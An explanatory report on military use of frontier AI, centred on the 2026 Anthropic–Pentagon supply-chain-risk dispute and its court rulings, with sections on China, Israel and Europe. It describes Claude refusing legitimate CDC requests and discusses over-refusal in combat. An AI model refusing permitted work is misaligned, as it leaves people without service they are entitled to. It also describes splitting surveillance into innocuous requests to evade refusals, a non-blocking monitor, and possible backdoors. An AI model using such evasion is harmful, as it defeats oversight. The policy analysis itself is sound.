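The EU's AI Act, the most detailed law on AI in any large market, exempts AI systems that are on the market or in use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether the user is an army or a private company (Article 2). The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI also excludes national defence.

The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. If an army lends a surveillance system to the police for ordinary law enforcement, the Act applies to that use. A company that sells the same system to armies and police forces must also comply with the Act for the police version. But a model that an army uses only to choose targets is exempt from the Act's requirements on risk, documentation and human oversight. National law and the law of armed conflict still apply, so a European soldier has the same duty as an American one to check whether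 a target is a school.

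## Who decides how a military may use a model, its developer or the government?

The Pentagon can choose whose models it buys, and a developer can normally decline terms it dislikes. In 2026 Anthropic declined the Pentagon's terms, and the government designated the company a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security. One court ruled that the designation was illegal punishment, but another upheld a parallel designation, which was still in force in late November. Regardless of who is right about the law, a developer can see and control very little once its model runs on a classified network.

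### Two limits and a deadline

Most details of the dispute come from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in which Judge Rita Lin relied mainly on facts neither side contested.

By January 2026 the Pentagon had looser terms than Anthropic's ordinary customers. It could, for example, use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations. But Anthropic's usage policy had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which Claude would pick and attack targets without a person deciding to. The Pentagon had not treated these limits as a security problem, and while they were in place it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

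The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot site. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, then spent three months exchanging emails and draft wording. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every AI contract include an any-lawful-use clause, which must have left Michael little room to compromise.

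The dispute worsened after an Anthropic executive asked a company that supplied software to the Pentagon about Claude's role in a military operation. Michael took this as a challenge to the military's use of the model. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic itself gave the court press reports identifying the operation as the capture of Nicolás Maduro. Lin could not tell from the record whether the executive was worried about morality, legality or Claude's ability to do the job. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop Claude's use in the operation, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to it.

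On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had other suppliers and would never let them veto its decisions. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk. Alternatively, he might force it to supply Claude without the limits under the Defense Production Act, which gives the government power over companies' output for national defence. These threats conflict, because the designation would mean Claude was too dangerous to use, while invoking the Act would mean the government could not do without it.

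Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said some uses were beyond what current AI could do safely and reliably. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some others. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and told every company that does business with the military to end all commercial activity with Anthropic. OpenAI signed its own agreement for classified networks the same day.

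Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March, under two statutes. Michael had written the memo justifying it, but he was still trying to reach a deal. On 4 March he wrote to Amodei in an email about the latest draft, "I think we are very close here."

The Pentagon has said it doesn't intend to use Claude for either of the banned purposes, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If that is true, the two sides were mostly fighting over who would interpret the limits. For example, an agency that had Claude profile a whole city to find a few foreign spies might call this counterintelligence, while Anthropic might call it mass surveillance. The government's lawyers would decide whether to go ahead under an any-lawful-use clause, but Anthropic's terms would let the company object even if the lawyers approved.

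### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the two statutes have different routes for appeal. Congress passed the first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, after worrying in 2010 about counterfeit parts and malicious code in military computers. The second, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Both let the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive work, but they define the risk differently.

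| | § 3252 | § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court | Federal trial court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
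| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the government, 25 September, by 2 to 1 |
| Does the supplier need a hostile motive? | Yes | No |
| Did the government punish Anthropic for its speech? | Yes | No |

Lin ruled that § 3252 is aimed at covert sabotage, and that a company doesn't become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. She also found the technical case against Anthropic very weak. Michael's four-page memo warned that the company might disable or alter Claude during an operation. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that it could not access a model on the Pentagon's systems. It then argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future version, but the Pentagon tests each new model and decides whether to install it.

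The Pentagon had also broken its own rules, which require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. The assessment came instead from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. The record also contained no real discussion of less intrusive measures, though the statute requires one.

Lin's most serious finding was that the government had violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Michael's memo said the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of the company. She also ruled against Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, which the government admitted had no basis in statute. She did not order the Pentagon to keep using Claude.

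A month later, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) for the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit. He reasoned that Anthropic deliberately changes what Claude does by training it to refuse some tasks. The majority considered this manipulation under § 4713, although RedState quotes Katsas as saying the judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions".

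Katsas also noted that Claude had refused government users' requests more than once. In one case described in Lin's order, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2025, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. Lin thought this was weak evidence about the version built for national security users. Katsas thought the refusals and the dispute over the overseas operation together gave the Pentagon good reason to doubt that Claude would work when needed.

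The judges also disagreed about which model mattered. Lin focused on the one the Pentagon had already tested and installed. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that Katsas said at the hearing in May that AI changes so fast that it made no difference whether the court considered that model or the one the Pentagon would need three months later. He has a point, since a military that depends on frontier AI also depends on its supplier's next model. But that is a reason to test the next model carefully before installing it, which the Pentagon could do.

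Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that a contractor would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. In her view, Congress wanted to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not from an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product.

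The D.C. Circuit's judges disagreed over the phrase "otherwise manipulate." Anthropic argued that it should mean something hostile because it ends a list that includes sabotage and malicious acts. The majority replied that the definition uses "manipulate" twice and that the word doesn't always imply bad intent, as the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains. The majority's reading is grammatically plausible but broad. All the leading developers train their models to refuse some requests, so they would all seem to meet the definition. In *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether the definition would also cover a cloud company that threatens to cut off a government customer over unpaid bills.

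The Pentagon must also find that an exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. These conditions could protect suppliers if judges enforced them strictly, but according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority quickly dismissed Anthropic's objections on this point.

The differences between the two statutes explain how Anthropic could be a risk under one and not the other, but not why the courts disagreed about free speech. Lin was also judging the posts by Trump and Hegseth, which were full of insults, while the D.C. Circuit was reviewing a procurement decision. But both courts had to decide what motivated the government's actions during the same few weeks. The timing and Michael's memo support Lin, while the D.C. Circuit could point out that the Pentagon had demanded the clause for months before Amodei publicly refused. The refusal probably caused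 the break, and the publicity probably made the response harsher.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November and said the case raised no legal questions of broad significance, Foretek (2026) reported for Law360. Courts seldom grant such requests, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects this one to succeed because since 2018 the court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are weak evidence, though the dissent and the conflict with Lin's ruling also make a rehearing more likely. The court had not announced a decision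 by 20 November.

### The case for the government

Elected officials and the officers under them, not a software company's managers, answer for what happens in a war. If a strike fails because a model declined an order, voters and Congress will blame the president and the generals. In *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT*, Albergotti (2026) expects the people accountable for military outcomes to decide how to use the technology.

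Amodei accepted this principle, and it is a good reason for the government to have the final say over its own operations, but it doesn't mean every supplier must sell for every purpose. Accountability also requires that people outside the government can find out what officials did. The results of an airstrike usually become public eventually, but a secret surveillance programme may never come to light. The Pentagon can also rewrite its policy on autonomous weapons without a vote. The argument is therefore weaker in the areas where Anthropic wanted limits.

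The government's second argument is that a supplier should not hold a veto. Michael stated in a court declaration that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. This arrangement would be useless in a missile attack lasting a few minutes. If Michael's account is accurate, the Pentagon was right to reject the arrangement.

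But Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. The company also had no technical means to stop a model that was already installed, so "veto" is a misleading word for the power it had in February. The word would fit much better if Anthropic trained a later model to refuse such tasks. The appeals court majority in Washington worried about this possibility, and Katsas wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" (quoted in Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

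It is dangerous for a military to depend on one restricted model, whatever the supplier intends. In May, Michael promised that the Pentagon would "never again" rely on one model as it had on Claude, according to Washington Technology's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. That danger justifies hiring several suppliers, as the Pentagon did within months, but doesn't by itself justify designating one of them as a threat.

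The best argument for designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, rather than just ending its contract, concerns subcontractors. If an integrator builds Claude into a weapons system, Anthropic's limits could restrict the Pentagon through a company that never agreed to them. Michael argued on CNBC on 20 November that the Pentagon's supply chain consists of weapons developers, so a model they can't use for their work is a risk to that supply chain. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him saying that Anthropic bans "weapons development" and "battlefield management applications".

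That doesn't match the limits Anthropic was defending. Anthropic had agreed to give up most of its restrictions, and RedState, which is sympathetic to the administration, reports that Anthropic allowed weapons development. Its ban on autonomous warfare could cause trouble for a company that builds autonomous drones, but the Pentagon could tell that company to use a different model for the drones without banning Claude from all its military work. Lin also noted that ordinary procurement rules seem able to deal with risky subcontractors.

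### The case for the company

Anthropic's first argument was that the law has fallen behind the technology. Amodei wrote to Michael that AI makes kinds of surveillance possible that "existing law was not written to address". He was correct, because the law is unsettled on buying people's location records and using a model to combine them. A promise to obey the law therefore protects Americans from mass surveillance less than it might seem to.

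A contract is a poor substitute for a law, however. It covers only one supplier, and the government can find another that accepts broader terms. The supplier can also change its mind, as Google did about its pledge not to build AI for weapons. Few voters would want the rules on surveillance to depend on what one company's managers think is right. Gaps in the law are a stronger reason for Congress to act than for letting companies fill them in the meantime.

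The argument about reliability is stronger, at least for weapons. Anthropic knows how it trained Claude and has seen how the model fails. It told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. On surveillance, it warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. A manufacturer that says its product isn't ready for a dangerous use deserves to be taken seriously, especially when refusing costs it money.

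Still, the Pentagon has evidence that the developer lacks. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test Claude on prompts that imitate real military work, and Anthropic neither runs nor supervises those tests. Developers have also missed serious misbehaviour in their own models, so neither side knows enough to judge alone. Evidence about reliability goes out of date, because a later model might be good enough for tasks that Claude could not do in February. A limit based on reliability should therefore come with an agreed test, and the limit should be lifted when a model passes it. Lin's order doesn't mention such a test, which might have been more useful for the negotiators to argue about than principle.

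Finally, a seller can normally refuse a customer's terms. Anthropic had offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, so its refusal is harder to describe as an attempt to seize control. But the right to refuse gives a seller little protection if the customer can then cut off its other business. Anthropic estimated that the measures Lin struck down could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. It was large enough to survive the dispute, and raised $81.3 billion on the stock market in November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. A smaller company that depends on defence contracts would probably have given in.

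Özden (2026), in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make*, suggests a broader version of this argument based on *303 Creative LLC v. Elenis*, in which the Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that Colorado could not make a web designer create wedding websites that contradicted her beliefs. By the same reasoning, the government could not make Anthropic create a Claude that accepts surveillance and autonomous killing. This depends on treating a trained model as a form of expression, and no court has ruled on it. The argument would help Anthropic only if the Pentagon's terms required new training. If the two limits on the national security version were purely contractual, as Lin's order describes them, Anthropic could have deleted them without changing the model.

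### What did the other developers accept?

Albergotti reports that Google and xAI accepted the any-lawful-use clause for GenAI.mil before OpenAI did and removed some of the restrictions in their models, but doesn't specify which ones. The changes could range from letting a model discuss explosives to letting it plan an attack, so it is hard to judge how much the two companies gave up.

OpenAI accepted the same clause for GenAI.mil in February 2026, after months of discussion about whether its employees would tolerate it. The contract allowed every lawful use, but OpenAI supplied the ordinary ChatGPT with its usual safeguards, so the model could still refuse some requests. Some employees supported the deal because they didn't want to give xAI's Grok an advantage.

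Much of OpenAI's agreement for classified networks is secret. The company has said the agreement restricts autonomous weapons and some surveillance of Americans. Those sound like the limits Anthropic lost its contract over, but the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and Claude's Split Personality* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, planned to rely on the company's own usage constraints rather than on protections written into the contract. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater".

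Amodei was criticising a competitor hours after losing the customer to it, so his opinion isn't independent, though it could still be right. A clause that bans a use outright gives more protection than one that bans it only where the law or Pentagon policy already does. Without the full text, outsiders can't tell which kind of clause OpenAI has. They also can't tell whether OpenAI won real concessions or found wording that both sides could call a victory.

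### "Minimal refusal rates"

One of the contract documents that The Intercept obtained says OpenAI's models for national security work should have "minimal refusal rates" for some military uses.

OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said the company "has never agreed to contract language requiring 'minimal refusal rates'", according to TechRadar's *The Pentagon reportedly asked OpenAI to provide an AI*. He said the document appeared to be an early Pentagon draft and that OpenAI had rejected the wording. A Pentagon representative said the phrase does not appear in any active contract.

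The Pentagon had released the document in response to a request for completed agreements, and one of its lawyers confirmed it, then withdrew the confirmation. Trevor Tiedeman, a Pentagon research official, said there may have been confusion between the released records and the signed ones. That is plausible, since agencies make filing mistakes, but outsiders can't check because OpenAI did not provide the complete contract.

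If the denials are accurate, the draft is evidence of what the Pentagon asked for, but not of what OpenAI delivered. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute reads "minimal refusal rates" as probably meaning "little or no safeguards". The phrase also has a more innocent reading, because the CDC has good reasons to ask about dangerous diseases and an army medic has good reasons to ask about nerve agents, and a model that refuses them is failing at its job. A contract could list the requests a model must answer and those it should still refuse, but "minimal refusal rates" would not distinguish between them.

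### Can anyone enforce a limit on a classified network?

Even if the Pentagon had signed a contract with both limits in it, Anthropic would have had to rely almost entirely on the Pentagon to obey them. According to Lin's order, once Claude is on a Pentagon system, Anthropic can't read the prompts, change the model or shut it down.

The developer would therefore learn of a breach only if someone such as a journalist, an integrator or a worried official told it. It could then end the contract or sue, but much of the evidence would be classified, and the installed copy would keep working in the meantime. Precise wording would still help, because most officials try to follow the rules, and a military lawyer can object more easily to a use that the contract plainly forbids. Under an any-lawful-use clause, that lawyer could object only on the basis of existing law.

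Trained refusals are part of the model and stay with it wherever it is used, so they don't depend on anyone's honesty. They work best when the purpose of a request is obvious. Anthropic has trained Claude not to help make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, and a request for a nerve agent recipe is fairly easy to recognise. Mass surveillance is much harder for a model to spot, because an agency could profile a city of 500,000 people by sending a separate request for each person, and each request would look like an ordinary investigation. Chinese hackers got past Claude's refusals in 2025 in much the same way.

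Autonomous weapons raise a similar problem. A model asked to label the vehicles in an image can't tell whether its answer will go to an analyst or straight to a missile. If Anthropic trained it to refuse whenever it was unsure, it would refuse a lot of legitimate work, possibly in the middle of a battle. So although refusals are the limit that a customer finds hardest to evade, they also do the most to justify the government's fears about reliability.

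Filters are separate programs that check what goes into a model or comes out of it. On commercial Claude, they can intervene during a conversation. According to the court record, the version for national security users has only a limited monitor, which gives each prompt a risk score but can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores. The blogger Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic could block requests and monitor queries, but the court record is better evidence because it rests on sworn statements that the government did not dispute.

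The scores could still be useful if an independent auditor used them to choose which requests to read. Suppose one request in 10,000 breaks the rules. An auditor who reads 1,000 requests at random has only about a 10 percent chance of finding a violation, and would have to read about 30,000 for a 95 percent chance. Suppose also that half of all violations are among the 1 percent of requests with the highest scores. One in 200 of those requests then breaks the rules, so the auditor needs to read only about 600 of them for the same 95 percent chance. The Pentagon's inspector general or a small team with security clearances could probably manage that. But this method would not catch an agency that moved the prohibited work to a different model or split it into requests too ordinary to score highly.

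Engineers who work inside the military, like those OpenAI agreed to provide, might notice things that no log would show, such as how staff have connected a model to other systems and whether a person still has to approve each strike. But they see only the projects they work on, and secrecy rules may stop them from telling their own managers what they saw. They also depend on the military's goodwill, so they may be reluctant to complain. They could report a suspected breach much more easily if the contract named a cleared official to receive such reports.

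Over time, a developer's main leverage is its ability to withhold the next model. Anthropic can't update Claude remotely, so it has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon then tests and installs. If a developer suspects a breach of contract, it can refuse to supply the replacement, leaving the customer with a model that becomes more outdated every month. This is a slow and clumsy way to enforce a contract, and it works only if rivals don't offer an equally good model on looser terms.

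## How do China, Israel and European countries use frontier AI?

China's army can choose among models from several Chinese developers, and anyone can download most of these models. Israel has built its own targeting software and a language model, but it has also relied on American cloud services. Most European armed forces buy from American companies, although France has its own developer, Mistral.

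The public evidence is mostly purchasing notices for China, leaks and interviews with intelligence officers for Israel, and official announcements for Europe. None of it helps much in judging how well the models work.

### Military-civil fusion

Military-civil fusion is China's strategy for joining its defence industry to the rest of its economy, so that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) can use civilian technology. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) traces the idea to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged state arms makers to produce civilian goods as well. Hu Jintao introduced the current term in 2007. Xi Jinping has put more emphasis on getting civilian companies to help the PLA, partly by making it easier for them to compete for defence contracts.

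Contract records suggest that China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) buys AI in something more like an ordinary market than a system in which every technology company works for the army. Three researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. Of the 338 organisations that won at least two, nearly three-quarters were companies that reported no state ownership. But 11 of the 15 most successful suppliers were state-owned companies or research institutions with ties to defence.

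Most of the contracts were small. The 2,090 notices that gave a price total $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000. That might pay for a trial or some office software, but not for a new command system. McFaul and colleagues could not tell whether government policy had brought in the private companies. Such a policy might not have been necessary, since the Pentagon also had to go to private companies for frontier AI.

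### What the Chinese army has asked for

Most Chinese developers publish their models' weights, or parameters, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026). These open-weight models suit armies well because they can run on a network with no internet connection, and the developer never sees what soldiers type.

A Reuters review reprinted in the Taipei Times (2025) found a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that indicated the use of DeepSeek and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* counts dozens of procurement documents over six months that called for tools based on DeepSeek. They are a tiny share of the notices on the procurement platform, which posts about 25,000 a day. Private companies won most of the contracts.

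McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, describe some of the requests:

- In March 2025 a unit in Anhui province wanted a cyber range, a network for practising attacks and defence, that worked with DeepSeek and was capable of "intelligent penetration".
- In August 2025 another unit wanted DeepSeek to translate, answer questions, draft documents, analyse flight paths and compare images.
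- Other notices asked for DeepSeek to help control groups of uncrewed vehicles, or for use with propaganda and "psychological attack" systems.

The PLA has since asked for more models. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) summarises an investigation by two committees of the US House of Representatives. In a May notice, the PLA requested DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and MiniMax models for an internal military network, where staff would use them to develop software and agents. In July, it requested DeepSeek or Qwen to help write medical records. The oldest notice in the summary, from October 2024, specified Zhipu's GLM models for an office network. The Pentagon uses its own chatbots for much of the same kind of work.

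The House investigation also cites a July notice for a cyber range that shares some wording with the Anhui notice. It could be a second project or a repeat of the first.

### What a tender proves

A tender shows that a unit wanted something, and often what for and how soon, but not that a company delivered it, that it worked or that anyone used it in an operation. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), which collects more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024, makes this point. Many of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, so they were probably experiments. The House committees did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

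An award notice is somewhat better evidence, because it shows that the army found a supplier. A patent application may show only that somebody had an idea. In a December 2024 application, a state-owned defence research institute proposed training a military language model on spies' reports, intercepts and satellite data (Recorded Future, 2025). The application is not evidence that the institute trained such a model.

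Public tenders also leave out classified projects, which may include the most important ones. But a search for "DeepSeek" will return routine software orders that mention the name only because it is fashionable.

A tender also does not show that the developer helped, because a contractor can download DeepSeek's models without asking the company. A US State Department spokesperson told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to Chinese military and intelligence operations, and DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters' questions. The House committees have more direct evidence about Zhipu. They found that people associated with a PLA cyber unit had visited the company's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. But the committees had only "moderate confidence" that the visits pointed to a channel between the unit and Zhipu, and they did not report what the visitors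 discussed.

Claims about performance need even more caution. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-powered system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a task they said would have taken human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify the claim. The comparison also gives the planners only about 17 seconds per scenario, which is too little time for what most officers would call planning.

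According to the Jamestown Foundation, specialists at a Chinese army academy thought DeepSeek's R1 model was too large for small autonomous platforms and that its V3 model sometimes assigned targets too aggressively. They reportedly also considered V3 more compact than R1. But DeepSeek built R1 on V3 and the two are the same size, so the technical details in this literature are not always reliable.

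Probasco and colleagues suggest that the PLA may want decision-support software partly because it does not trust its officers' judgement. That could make automation bias worse, because an officer whose superiors trust the software more than they trust the officer will find it hard to overrule a bad recommendation.

### What China still gets from abroad

The PLA has kept looking for American chips, though it doesn't need an American company's permission to run DeepSeek. The research company WireScreen analysed more than 3,800 military tenders and found 540 requests for specific chips and computing equipment between 2019 and 2025, according to The Wire China. Nearly half were for Nvidia's A100 and A800 chips, which the United States restricts. Universities with military ties were also still using Nvidia chips. Reuters found 35 of their patent applications that mentioned the A100 and 15 that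 cited Huawei's Ascend hardware.

Chinese military researchers have also used outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train Chinese ones, according to a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents (Baptista, 2026, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*). Sunny Cheung, a Jamestown fellow who analysed over 60 of the papers, told Reuters that the researchers were capturing the models' reasoning steps as well as their answers (Aaj News, *Chinese military used US AI models to train defence systems*). Training on these outputs gives a military laboratory a smaller model that it can run privately and that the American developer can't switch off.

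One Chinese military tender involved both Chinese and American technology. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100s, which are restricted American chips, to run a Qwen model and "DeepSeek-70B". The second model is probably a version of Llama, made by the American company Meta, that DeepSeek trained on answers from its own R1 model.

### Israel's targeting systems

Israel's best-known military AI systems, Gospel and Lavender, are not language models. Gospel recommends buildings to strike. Lavender uses patterns in surveillance data to score how likely a person is to belong to an armed group.

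Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from an April 2024 investigation by +972 Magazine and the Hebrew news site Local Call, which interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that early in the Gaza war Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that a sample check had found errors in about 10 percent of cases. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were marked by mistake. They also said that officers sometimes spent only about 20 seconds on a target, mostly to confirm that it was a man.

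The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. The disagreement is partly about how people used the output. Relying on a score to settle whether someone is a militant is much more dangerous than using it to decide whom to investigate.

Language software can affect these lists even when it doesn't choose targets, because it translates and transcribes the material that analysts rely on. In February 2025, an Israeli intelligence officer told the Associated Press that a machine translation had confused two meanings of an Arabic word, which can refer to a "payment" or to the grip of a rocket-propelled grenade launcher. The person checking the translation at first missed the mistake. If the officer hadn't noticed it, people talking about money could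 have ended up on a target list.

### A model trained on intercepted conversations

Unit 8200, Israel's main surveillance unit, has also built its own large language model. In March 2025 The Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that the unit was training it on intercepted Palestinian phone calls and text messages. Commercial models had learned mostly from written Arabic on the internet, which differs a lot from the dialects people use on the phone. Chaked Roger Sayedoff, a former military intelligence technologist, told a conference in 2024 that the project needed "psychotic amounts" of text. Reservists who worked for American technology companies provided some of the expertise.

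The model was still in training in the second half of 2024, and the reporters could not establish whether the unit had used it. Such a tool could let an officer ask in plain language who had complained about soldiers in a certain village. Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch called it a "guessing machine" and warned that its guesses could incriminate people.

The project suggests that a country without a leading AI company can still build a useful specialised model if it has data nobody else has. This is a much smaller task than building a general model to match Claude or GPT. Israel also continued to use American models.

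### How Microsoft withdrew its services

The Associated Press reported that in March 2024 the Israeli military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI artificial intelligence was nearly 200 times as high as just before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. This ratio doesn't show how much the military used in total. The military got OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud, Azure. OpenAI said it had no partnership with the Israeli military.

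In May 2025 Microsoft said it had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, but admitted that it could not see what customers did on their own servers. In August The Guardian and its partners reported that Unit 8200 was keeping a vast archive of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's Azure data centres in Europe.

Microsoft opened a new review, and on 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that it had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Smith said the company does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft based its decision on its own business records and did not read the customer's data. Its other work for the Israeli military, including cybersecurity, continued.

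The withdrawal shows that a cloud company can enforce its terms against an army, but it came late. Journalists found the archive before Microsoft did, and The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 had moved the data out within days of the August article, so the unit apparently kept its recordings even though it lost some tools.

A government can also try to rule out such a withdrawal in advance. In October 2025 The Guardian reported on leaked documents about Project Nimbus, Israel's 2021 cloud contract with Google and Amazon. The documents indicated that the companies had agreed not to restrict Israel's use of their products, even if that use broke their usual terms of service.

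### Britain's American suppliers

Britain has no leading AI developer of its own, since Google DeepMind is based in London but has an American owner. The government has tried to compensate by building expertise in testing, through AISI, and by signing a series of agreements. A memorandum with Anthropic in February 2025 focused on public services. Another with OpenAI that July listed defence and security among the areas where the government might use OpenAI's models. Both are voluntary and don't commit either side to a purchase.

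Britain has made firmer commitments to the companies that supply software and computing. In September 2025 the Ministry of Defence chose Google for a £400 million cloud system isolated from the public internet. The same month, Palantir promised to invest up to £1.5 billion in Britain. The ministry, in turn, agreed to look for up to £750 million of defence work with the company over five years, which would include AI tools for planning and targeting. In December the ministry gave Palantir a contract worth about £240 million without a competition.

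Britain may get good software this way, but it is making its armed forces dependent on both Palantir and whichever developer's model Palantir uses. The American experience suggests that the model could be easier to replace than Palantir.

### Mistral, Helsing and NATO

France has gone further towards using its own models. In January 2026 its armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral, a Paris-based developer that publishes the weights of many of its models. The agreement covers the armed forces and several public research bodies, and the models run on infrastructure under French control. A framework agreement sets terms for later orders, so it isn't evidence of how much soldiers use the models.

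Using Mistral's models gives France more control over its military AI, but they have been less capable than the best American ones. American export policy could still affect French military AI, because the computing centre Mistral announced in 2025 was to use 18,000 Nvidia chips.

In February 2025 Mistral began working with Helsing, a German defence company, on "vision-language-action" models. These turn images and ordinary-language instructions into actions for a machine. An operator might tell a drone to search the far side of a hill, and the model would work out where to fly.

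Most of Helsing's known work does not involve frontier models. In 2025 its software flew a Swedish Gripen fighter in tests, with a safety pilot on board. That software learned air combat in simulations and was not a language model. Helsing's drones and aircraft software are therefore poor evidence that European armies are using frontier models in combat.

In March 2025, NATO bought a version of Maven from the American company Palantir for Allied Command Operations, the headquarters that runs its military operations. The purchase was completed only six months after NATO first set out its requirements. NATO said the system included large language models but did not name them. A French officer who uses Mistral's models in Paris could therefore use Palantir's software when working at NATO's headquarters in Belgium.

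### Who can switch a model off?

How much power a developer keeps depends mostly on where its model runs.

| Arrangement | Can the developer see how the army uses it? | Can it switch off the current version? | Can it withhold the next version? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted service, such as Unit 8200's tools on Azure | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Closed model on the army's own network, such as Claude at the Pentagon | Only what the army shares | No | Yes |
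| Open-weight model on the army's own network, such as DeepSeek in China | Only what the army shares | No | Only by not publishing it |

Microsoft cut off Unit 8200's access to some of its cloud and AI services. DeepSeek could not do the same to the PLA, because the PLA can run DeepSeek's open-weight models on its own computers. Open weights protect a peaceful country from a supplier that changes its mind, but they also prevent a developer from cutting off an army that uses its model for atrocities.

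Downloading a model does not guarantee access to later versions. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and its partner committee say that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. A European army that had downloaded an older Chinese model could keep using it, but would have to fix any flaws itself and would fall further behind each month. The model could also contain hidden backdoors. The committees warn that companies can adapt and rename a downloaded model, so an army could be running a Chinese one without knowing it.

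A country without its own frontier developer depends on both a foreign developer and that developer's government. An ally that relied on Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5 to defend its networks would have lost access when the American export controls of June 2026 took effect, though it had done nothing wrong and no one at Anthropic wanted to cut it off.

In December 2025 the Swiss magazine Republik reported that Swiss army staff had advised against Palantir's software, partly because they thought there was no technical way to rule out American access to the army's data. Palantir disputed this. Running software on local servers reduces the risk, but the army still needs the supplier for updates.

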